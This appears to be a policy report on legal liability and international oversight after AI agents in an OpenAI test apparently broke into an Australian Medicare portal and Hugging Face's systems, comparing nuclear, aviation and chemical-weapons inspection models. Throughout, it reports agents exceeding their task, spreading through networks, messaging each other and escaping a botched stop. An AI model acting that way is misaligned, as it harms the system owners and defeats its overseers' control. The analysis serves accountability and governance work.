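The cybercrime treaties are binding, but they mainly help police. Under the Budapest Convention, Australian police could ask the United States to preserve OpenAI's records for at least 60 days while they prepared a formal request to obtain them. Those records could show what instructions the agent received and when OpenAI's staff noticed the intrusion. But this procedure is for criminal investigations, and Australia has not opened one.

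The UN's Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in 2024, could extend this kind of cooperation to more countries once 40 states have ratified it, but the United States did not sign it at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The UN treaty also requires intent for illegal access. The Budapest Convention requires members to make companies liable when poor supervision allows a crime, but only if a "natural person" committed the crime for the company's benefit. A country could therefore comply with the Budapest Convention and still have no offence that covers the Medicare breach.

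### If the agent had worked for an intelligence agency

If a foreign intelligence agency had sent the agent into the portal, its state would be responsible for the agency's actions, because the agency is an organ of the state. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even when an organ exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. If the agency had told the agent to collect only public data and the agent went further, the state would therefore struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

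If the agency had hired a contractor, Australia might have to rely on Article 8 and show evidence of instructions or control. The International Law Commission's commentary suggests checking whether unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If an agent sent to collect Australian health data broke into a Medicare portal, the break-in would probably count as incidental.

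Australia would also need to show which obligation the state had broken. International law does not generally prohibit spying, and states disagree about whether secretly reading another government's files violates its sovereignty. Deleting Medicare records or stopping payments would be a much clearer breach.

The officers who ordered the intrusion would have had the intent criminal law requires, but their government would be unlikely to hand them over. A civil claim would probably fail too, because Australia's Foreign States Immunities Act lets people sue a foreign state for certain injuries and for damage to tangible property, which does not include copied data. The victim would therefore be less likely to get compensation from a state that attacked deliberately than from a careless company.

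### If nobody knew who operated the agent

Now suppose the agent ran on an open-weight model and nobody could identify its operator. If the operator meant to break in, the ordinary hacking offence would apply, but the police would have no suspect. An agent identifier would help only if the operator had left it in place.

Services Australia might then sue the model's developer. The developer could argue that it did not choose the target or run the agent, and that others altered the model after its release. Keith reports that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model. The agency's claim would be stronger if the developer had published the model without testing it, despite evidence that it could attack real networks.

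The EU's new product liability rules would not help an agency in this position. They treat software as a product and apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals, not public bodies. They also exempt free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

Three Harvard researchers propose classifying AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, much as medieval English law classified animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that owners answered for dangerous dogs, while people hunted down wolves, which had no owners. Under this scheme, a cyber-capable agent without a known operator is like a wolf, and stopping it matters more than finding someone to sue.

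Due diligence is most useful in this version. Australia might trace the attack to rented servers in another country without learning who had rented them. Once Australia told that country's government, the government could no longer claim ignorance. If it could shut down the servers and did nothing, Australia would have a claim against it for harm done after the warning, but not before, provided the duty is binding.

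### Whether developers escape existing law

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's legal technology centre, think existing law can deal with autonomous agents, according to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. They argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds of their own, so courts can also attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it without treating the system as a legal person.

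Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, how far it encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where people use it. The Medicare agent would score highly on autonomy, because nobody directed it to the portal. These factors are not a recognised legal test. They suit civil claims better than criminal trials, because a conviction would punish people for an intention that none of them had.

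*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) takes the opposing view that there are essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Srinivasan identifies one such gap, which arises when agents from several companies pass tasks to one another and cause harm in a combination no person chose. AB 316 prevents the companies from blaming the AI but does not determine which of them should pay.

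Contracts can also shift the cost away from developers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms don't usually bind an outside victim, who can still sue the provider, but they may leave a small customer with a bill it can't pay.

Existing civil law can identify who should answer when a lab's own test goes wrong. In the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions, OpenAI built the models, launched the agents and was responsible for supervising them. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, says of such cases in Keith's report that the lawyers are "coming for your company". Developers can avoid liability more easily when a customer or a stranger runs the model.

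Victims of lab tests mainly lack evidence and losses that a court will compensate, so new theories of machine intent would do little for them. A duty to warn them and preserve the records would help more. The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October by US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would go further by exposing companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability if those agents hack something.

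### What a claimant could obtain today

The prospects depend more on the identity of the operator and the type of loss than on how autonomous the agent was.

| Claimant | Best available route | What it might obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Negligence claim against OpenAI | Cost of investigation and repairs | The loss is small and purely financial |
| Medicare patients | None at present | Nothing | OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached their records |
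| Hugging Face | Negligence claim or settlement | Cost of rebuilding systems and replacing credentials | A court must recognise a duty to prevent this kind of loss |
| Australia, against the United States | Diplomatic protest | Help with evidence, or a promise of earlier warnings | No attribution and no proof of knowledge |
| Victim of a foreign intelligence agency | A claim by the victim's government | An apology, compensation or countermeasures | Proof, and disagreement about spying |
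| Victim of an unknown operator | Request to the country hosting the servers | An end to the attack | Nobody to sue |

Hugging Face has the strongest civil case because it suffered the most damage. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, which can include the cost of responding to an attack. But the relevant offences require intentional or knowing conduct, and the Act rules out claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face would do better to sue for ordinary negligence.

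If Services Australia won damages in an Australian court, it could probably enforce the award in California, which generally recognises foreign money judgments. That recognition law does not cover foreign fines, so collecting an Australian penalty would depend on what OpenAI owns in Australia or on its wish to keep doing business there.

Australia could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice without American consent, because the US withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Australia could not expect much help from the Security Council either, because the US has a veto there. It could lawfully take countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes the US, only if the US had first broken international law.

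Insurance could pay some victims who have no realistic claim. Keith reports that legal experts have discussed compulsory AI insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act. That American law requires nuclear reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. An AI fund could also compensate the victims of unidentified operators, as some countries do for people hit by uninsured drivers, but labs would then pay for attacks that didn't involve their models.

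## Which international bodies could oversee cyber-capable agents

No international body is responsible for investigating an intrusion like the Medicare breach or warning governments that might be hit next. Several bodies study AI, test it or write standards for it, but none can make a lab hand over its records. By late 2026, more than 30 governments had asked UN members to explore creating a new institution. Supporters usually want to model it on an existing agency, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. But software agents differ from nuclear material in important ways.

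### The bodies that exist now

The United Nations has two AI bodies, one for evidence and one for discussion. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) trace both to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory group.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the evidence. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says in *AI panel races against time* (2026) that they serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN itself. The Panel has no right to see a lab's records, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI, which leaves out many of the agents that states might use for hacking. It can work fairly quickly, as it published a preliminary report in July and had a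 brief on the loss of human control ready by 21 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres encouraged labs and AI safety institutes to engage with the Panel.

Governments discuss that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was the first time all UN members had met specifically to discuss governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The second will be in New York in May 2027. Countries without AI labs can take part, but the Dialogue produces a summary by its chairs and creates no obligations.

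Before then, the General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. Biometric Update says the meeting is meant to build political support for the May session. Informal meetings do not adopt resolutions, and even the Assembly's formal resolutions only recommend action to states.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, if it finds a threat to international peace and none of its five permanent members uses a veto. Amodei addressed the Council on 23 September. According to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted model evaluation and the verification of commitments to keep pace with the technology, along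 with common tests for loss of control and a system for reporting AI incidents that significantly affect global security.

Most of the practical skill lies outside the UN, in a network of AI security institutes that began work in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members voluntarily compare testing methods and run joint exercises, including one in 2025 on whether agents leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

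In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes reports in which companies describe how they follow the code, but it does not inspect the labs to verify the reports. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards, and Biometric Update reports that its security group now has 25 projects on agents, up from eight a year earlier. Poorer countries are better represented in that group than in the G7 or the OECD. At its June meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that the World Bank supports.

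| Body | What it does | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Assesses evidence | Nobody |
| Global Dialogue | Brings governments together to talk | Nobody |
| UN General Assembly | Recommends action | No state or lab, on AI |
| UN Security Council | Responds to threats to peace | States, if no permanent member vetoes |
| Network of AI institutes | Compares tests and runs joint ones | Nobody |
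| G7 and OECD | Maintain a voluntary code and publish company reports | Nobody |
| ITU | Writes technical standards | Nobody, unless a state puts a standard into law |

Even an order from the Security Council would reach a lab only through the laws of the state where it operates.

### The Finland–Norway call

The declaration led by Finland and Norway and the joint statement by 21 countries and the European Commission, both reported in the press in September, are the same text. The official version, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the Commission. The figure of 21 countries comes from *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which covers the Dutch government's release of the text the next day. Finland's president and prime minister both signed,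 which may explain the difference.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

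None of this is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the text does not directly call for slower development. The demand for testing before deployment has the same weakness as most national AI laws, because it would miss models that a lab never releases.

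Support has grown since September. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, counted 32 states and the Commission as supporters by late November. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list on 22 September. ChannelNews suggested at the time that some of them might prefer writing their own text to signing someone else's. France did launch its own call seven weeks later, and Britain has kept to its plan for an agreement through the G20.

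### Paris, Bridgetown and a proposed convention

President Macron of France gathered governments, companies and researchers on 9 November for what became the Paris Call. The first signatories included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed, but the first list did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese lab.

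The Paris commitments address what went wrong in 2026 more directly than the September text does. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to set up ways to interrupt their systems and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. The evaluations would cover loss of control as well as misuse, and results that are safe to publish would go into a public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm that crosses borders. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to study a new mechanism for international cooperation.

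Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, which also reports that the call had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November.

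Macron made that argument in a video message to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November. Guterres asked states there to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The summit closed with a weaker call for member states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, so no government has accepted the one-year deadline that Guterres requested.

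Under the framework, which would not be a treaty, countries would keep their own rules but share some features, such as comparable evaluations, common terms and a way to learn from serious incidents and near misses, Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill expects the work to continue at the Global Dialogue in May, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December 2027. Guterres's year will end a few weeks before the Manchester summit. He leaves office at the end of this December, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

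On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a more formal arrangement, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Under this kind of treaty, states accept general commitments first and negotiate the detailed rules later. Balakrishnan cited the ITU as an example for technical standards and the atomic energy agency as one for verification. Biometric Update reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to begin negotiations. The signatories argue that countries without major labs need a say because these countries are bringing AI into public services but have no influence over how companies build it.

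### Inspecting countable material

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1957, the IAEA has checked that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their material and admit inspectors, who weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. If a state breaks the rules, the IAEA can report it to the Security Council.

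The system depends on simple accounting. Inspectors calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 82 kg. The missing amount is 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. If someone steals a copy of an AI model, however, the developer still has the original, so the same calculation gives zero. The thief can carry the copy on an ordinary storage drive.

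Regroup Playbook concludes that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for software that people can easily copy, alter and share. This is true of the models themselves, but large clusters of AI chips are easier to find and count. Even so, counting chips would not reveal that the agents running on them had begun leaving each other messages.

The most useful part of the nuclear model is the inspectors' right of entry. IAEA inspectors do not have to worry about whether a government will invite them back, as METR worried about OpenAI. In 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which showed the danger of visiting only the sites that a state declares. Many states have since accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access at short notice. An AI inspectorate would need similar access to unreleased models from the start.

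An international AI agency would also need to avoid the largest exemption in the nuclear system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections, although all five have volunteered some of their sites. An AI agency with the same exemption could require inspections in Norway and Kenya but not at most of the leading AI labs, because the United States and China are among the five exempt states.

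OpenAI's leaders have proposed an IAEA-style authority that could require audits and restrict how widely companies deploy their systems. This authority would be much stronger than the IAEA, which can't order a state to shut down a reactor. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, but it wasn't founded until 1957, and the treaty that made inspections compulsory took effect only in 1970.

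### Common standards with national enforcement

Regroup Playbook prefers the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 nations met in Chicago to agree on rules for air travel after the war. The United States wanted open skies for its large aircraft industry, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled that dispute, but their technical committees agreed on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, which ICAO has maintained since 1947.

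National regulators, not ICAO, license pilots and ground aircraft, using standards that now fill 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. States generally recognise one another's certificates if these meet the common minimum, so an airline doesn't need a new safety certificate for every country it flies to. According to Biometric Update, it is still unclear whether one country would accept an AI evaluation carried out in another.

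Aviation standards are enforced largely through access to markets. ICAO audits how well states supervise aviation, and the EU can ban airlines whose home regulators are too weak. An airline that wants to fly to the EU therefore has a reason to comply even if its own government is lax. Macron's idea to make market access conditional on the Paris principles would put similar pressure on AI labs.

Aviation also has a useful rule about who investigates accidents. Under an ICAO annex, the state where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the states of the aircraft's operator and manufacturer can take part. Investigators look for causes rather than someone to punish. If a similar rule had covered agents, Australia could have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach with American help. Australia would also need a right to the operator's records, because the most important evidence about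 an agent stays with its operator, whereas aircraft wreckage is usually at the crash site.

Aviation also has procedures for stopping. A telecommunications fault recently led American regulators to order the longest nationwide ground stop since the September 2001 attacks. Controllers followed existing procedures, and more than 3,500 aircraft landed safely within about four hours. Labs could agree on similar procedures in advance, including who stops a test, in what order, and how they check that nothing is still running, which OpenAI got wrong in July.

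The comparison is weakest on speed. ICAO typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into an adopted standard. If the length of the cyber tasks that agents can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in those two years. A detailed rule about sandboxes would be obsolete before it took effect. The standards would therefore have to specify results, such as two independent barriers between a test and the internet, and leave the methods to guidance that experts could change in weeks.

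Safety may also be harder to separate from commerce than it was in Chicago. A rule on testing before publication, for example, would burden developers of open-weight models most. The Chicago Convention excludes military and police aircraft, so a close copy would not cover agents that governments use for spying.

### Inspections on demand

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) deals with chemicals that, like cyber-capable agents, can have both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and amount. A factory can make a toxic chemical for plastics but not for a weapon. Similarly, an agent that finds a flaw in a hospital's network may be helping to fix it or preparing to attack.

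OPCW inspectors make routine visits to declared sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse, although the organisation's executive council can block a request by a three-quarters vote. The state can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or limiting what inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. AI labs worried about revealing their training methods would want similar protections.

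A challenge inspection is too slow to stop an attack. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, for a total of five days. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in about half a day. Inspectors who got in after five days could still learn what had happened, but only if the lab had a duty to preserve its records, because deleted files don't leave residue the way chemicals do.

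The accuser must also know which site to inspect. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it could not have named OpenAI's research clusters. The OPCW partly addressed this problem in 2018 by setting up a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A similar small team could do a clearinghouse's job of tracing unknown agents, and would be more useful in the first days after an attack than the right to inspect a particular building.

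Political reluctance has been the larger problem in practice. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A request amounts to a public accusation, and governments have preferred to raise their suspicions privately. States would probably be just as reluctant under an AI treaty, especially if the accused state hosted the models that the accuser's hospitals and banks relied on.

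### A panel that establishes the facts

A scientific panel avoids accusations of this kind because it assesses evidence and leaves decisions to governments. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose first report in 1990 helped prepare the climate convention that states signed in 1992. A panel can publish findings without waiting for every government to agree on a response. The UN's AI Panel has already done so, treating the Hugging Face incident as a warning about loss of control.

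Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but labs hold most of the evidence about AI agents. The Panel therefore relies on what labs publish, what evaluators can learn by invitation and what governments choose to share. Its subject is also very broad. Hickok and colleagues describe a preliminary report that covered human rights violations, harm to women and children and the erosion of democratic institutions. These serious matters leave less time for the details of containing agents during a test.

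The Panel could still compare incidents across labs and publish the common causes, which nobody does now. It would need the labs' own incident reports, though somebody could first remove the companies' names and any details that would help an attacker.

### A network of national institutes

The network of AI institutes has staff who can run the tests, and several members already have access to unreleased models. The network can begin new work without seeking approval from nearly 200 governments. The signatories of the Paris Call also want their common method for evaluating models to build on the network's work.

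Banking offers an encouraging precedent. In 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad, central bankers from ten countries set up the Basel Committee. Its standards have no legal force, but governments have put many of them into national law, partly because investors and foreign supervisors distrust banks that do not meet them. AI institutes could also write standards and leave it to legislators to make them compulsory.

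The network's members have very different powers, however. The EU can demand a lab's documents, while Britain's AISI can only request them. If a lab refuses AISI, the other members cannot overrule the lab. Another American order like the June directive could disrupt the network's joint work. China was not among the founding members, although AISI and CAISI have assessed a Chinese open-weight model together.

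Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports closer technical exchanges while accepting that states may monitor models in different ways. A network suits that view because its members can agree on how to measure whether an agent stays within its task even if they disagree about what should happen to a model that does not.

### How the models perform

The table compares the five models if governments adapted each one to AI agents.

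| Function | Atomic energy | Aviation | Chemical weapons | Scientific panel | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Could check that labs test | Common test standards | Little help | Reviews methods | Strongest |
| Containment | Inspects declared sites | Common rules, national enforcement | Inspects declared sites | Advice | Shared methods |
| Reporting | States declare what they hold | Strongest | States declare what they do | Publishes lessons | Possible if members agree |
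| Tracing | Weak | Registers honest operators | Can investigate who was responsible | None | Members can compare traces |
| Access limits | Little help | Common rules for licences | Limits on trade | None | Advice |
| Investigation | Strong at declared sites | Strong, led by the affected state | Strong on paper | Limited to evidence it receives | Depends on national law |
| Stopping | Refers breaches to the Security Council | Left to states | Refers serious breaches to the UN | None | Left to states |

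None of the bodies in the table has much power to stop a system. International agencies rarely give orders to companies, and the inspectorates in the table can do little more than report a state that ignores them. A new AI agency would probably work the same way, so it would still need national regulators who could pause a test within half an hour. Inspection agencies are also better at finding what a government has concealed than what a lab has overlooked, and the main problem in July was something a lab had overlooked.

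The aviation model best fits accidents like those of 2026, because it deals with private operators that mostly want to be safe and need to work across borders. The nuclear and chemical models are better suited to the danger that a state secretly builds cyber agents or uses them against others. Their inspection powers would matter more in that case, but states would also resist them more.

### What could begin without a treaty

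Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws instead, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the delay, but those laws are a poor substitute. Hacking offences usually require intent, and the EU's AI Act may not cover a model that never leaves the lab. Governments could instead combine the network's tests, aviation-style reporting rules and the Panel's public findings, and make them compulsory through national law.

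Warnings are the easiest place to start. More than 100 states have already named officials for a UN directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents, which opened in 2024. Governments could agree to use the directory for incidents involving agents, adopt a standard form for the first warning, and require their own labs to report to the national contact within a day. If OpenAI first learned of the Medicare breach in August, as it says, such a rule would not have prevented the breach, but Australia would have heard about it between one and six weeks earlier.

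The network could next agree on a common test of whether agents stay within their task, and its members could accept one another's results. This would spare labs from repeating the test in every country. In return, governments should insist that testing begin when a model first uses tools. Each institute would have to disclose how much access it had to the model, so that others could judge how far to trust its result.

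States would compel labs by setting conditions for selling in their markets. The EU already has a law it can use, and Australia plans duties that would cover every frontier company operating there. If the 32 states behind the September call put similar conditions into law or public contracts, a lab would find them harder to ignore than one state's rules. Berliner Zeitung reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the right to switch off an AI system to be a condition of buying it. Barbados has little bargaining power alone, but it could share a standard contract with larger buyers. Such a clause would protect a customer only from the agent it had bought, not from other agents that broke into its systems.

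Many countries would need help to use any of this, because a warning is of little use to a government that has nobody to act on it. According to a World Bank report cited by HeadTopics, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network already has 27 centres of expertise across five regions, and these could host shared response teams. Guterres has proposed a fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors.

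This combination would cover testing, reporting and much of the investigation for labs that want to sell in participating countries. It would help little with an operator who runs an open-weight model on private machines, and it would give nobody the right to enter a lab in a state that refused. Governments would need a treaty to establish that right, and the consent of the states that host the labs would matter most.

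## What stops states from agreeing

Most of the leading labs are in the United States and China, so a treaty that let inspectors into them would need both governments' consent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Rivalry is one reason, but states also want to use cyber agents themselves and have few ways to check what others do with theirs. Countries without labs may reject rules they had no part in writing. Negotiating a treaty can also take years, while agents improve within months.

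### Rivalry between the United States and China

President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he reportedly told Fox News in November that he and Xi Jinping both want regulations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in talks with China. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which he said the talks should guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also wants American labs to stay ahead, to protect against Chinese models that he says attackers are using.

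China speaks more warmly of international rules than the United States does. World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* reports that in a joint statement with the Netherlands on 25 November, China supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. But China shows no more interest in slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said in early December that development comes first. Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports that he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gao doesn't set policy, but the restrictions he describes would arguably cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

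Both governments have reasons to distrust a general slowdown. It could leave China permanently behind, and the United States could lose its lead if China cheated. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that the modest results of the leaders' September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support.

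At that summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced this on 25 September and China confirmed it the next day. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". Neither statement defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House also did not say when the channel would start or what information the two sides would share.

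It is uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during trade talks in September as the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials would hold the next formal dialogue on 27 November, and Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming on 24 November. Neither government is known to have announced a result by early December.

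The planned agenda was more specific than the September statements. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that China hoped to discuss which risks count as major, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens if one doesn't. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the main dispute is over who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report. If each side decides for itself, either can stay silent about an embarrassing case.

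The two governments have kept these talks separate from their other disputes, which is the best reason to doubt that rivalry will prevent an agreement. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. China still attended the talks, and the American trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those controls again, and the leaders still met in Shenzhen that week.

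Rivals can also fear the same accident. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot this spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. A confrontation over the mistake would have hurt both countries, though neither government has linked the episode to the new channel. The Pentagon declined to comment.

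### States want cyber agents for themselves

The governments that would have to restrict cyber agents are also customers for them. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to allow their AI on classified systems. In June, news reports said that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Claude Mythos for offensive operations. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes these developments and an August presidential memorandum that creates a programme for private companies to hack foreign cybercrime groups under federal control. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, and under it companies are to treat a group as a legitimate target unless American intelligence can show that a foreign government is behind it.

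That presumption is risky because some criminal groups also work for governments. If one of these groups came under attack, the government it works for might not know whether the attacker was a contractor, the American military or an AI agent that had gone beyond its assigned target.

States are unlikely to ban the agents their intelligence agencies use, because agents promise faster operations on a larger scale and each state expects its rivals to use them. The US Army Cyber Institute's Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, assume that agents will soon be part of daily military cyber operations. They warn of a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to direct them, but want to close it "without ceding the advantages" that agents provide. Compliance with a ban would also be nearly impossible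 to check, because intelligence agencies work in secret.

States have sometimes agreed to limit particular uses instead. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The security company FireEye saw fewer break-ins by Chinese groups in the following months, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. A narrow promise can influence behaviour for a while, but without an agreed way to check compliance, nobody can be sure how much it achieved.

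The strongest candidate for a narrow rule is a ban on using agents against nuclear command systems. Even an agent sent only to read files could look like preparation for a first strike, and a mistake could disable the warnings that keep a crisis under control. Each nuclear power therefore gains from its own systems being left alone. The ban's weakness is that these systems are also among the most valuable targets for spies.

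A rule protecting hospitals has other advantages. The laws of war already protect them, attacking one has little military value, and the victim can usually see the damage. But hospitals hold records that interest intelligence agencies, so states are more likely to accept a ban on disrupting hospitals than a ban on entering their networks. Experience with other civilian services is discouraging. Under UN norms dating from 2015, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese state-backed group had got into water, energy and transport networks and was preparing to disrupt them. China denied it.

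A state can sincerely accept a rule and its agent can still break it, a difficulty that older agreements did not face. An agent chasing stolen passwords might enter a hospital's network even though no officer chose that target. A rule about targets therefore needs technical limits on where agents can go and a reliable way to stop them. For operations by private companies, Just Security recommends testing on simulated networks, approval by senior officials, live monitoring and tamper-proof logs. Intelligence agencies could adopt the same precautions without revealing anything about their targets to a rival.

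Trump and Xi have taken a small step in this direction. On 20 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

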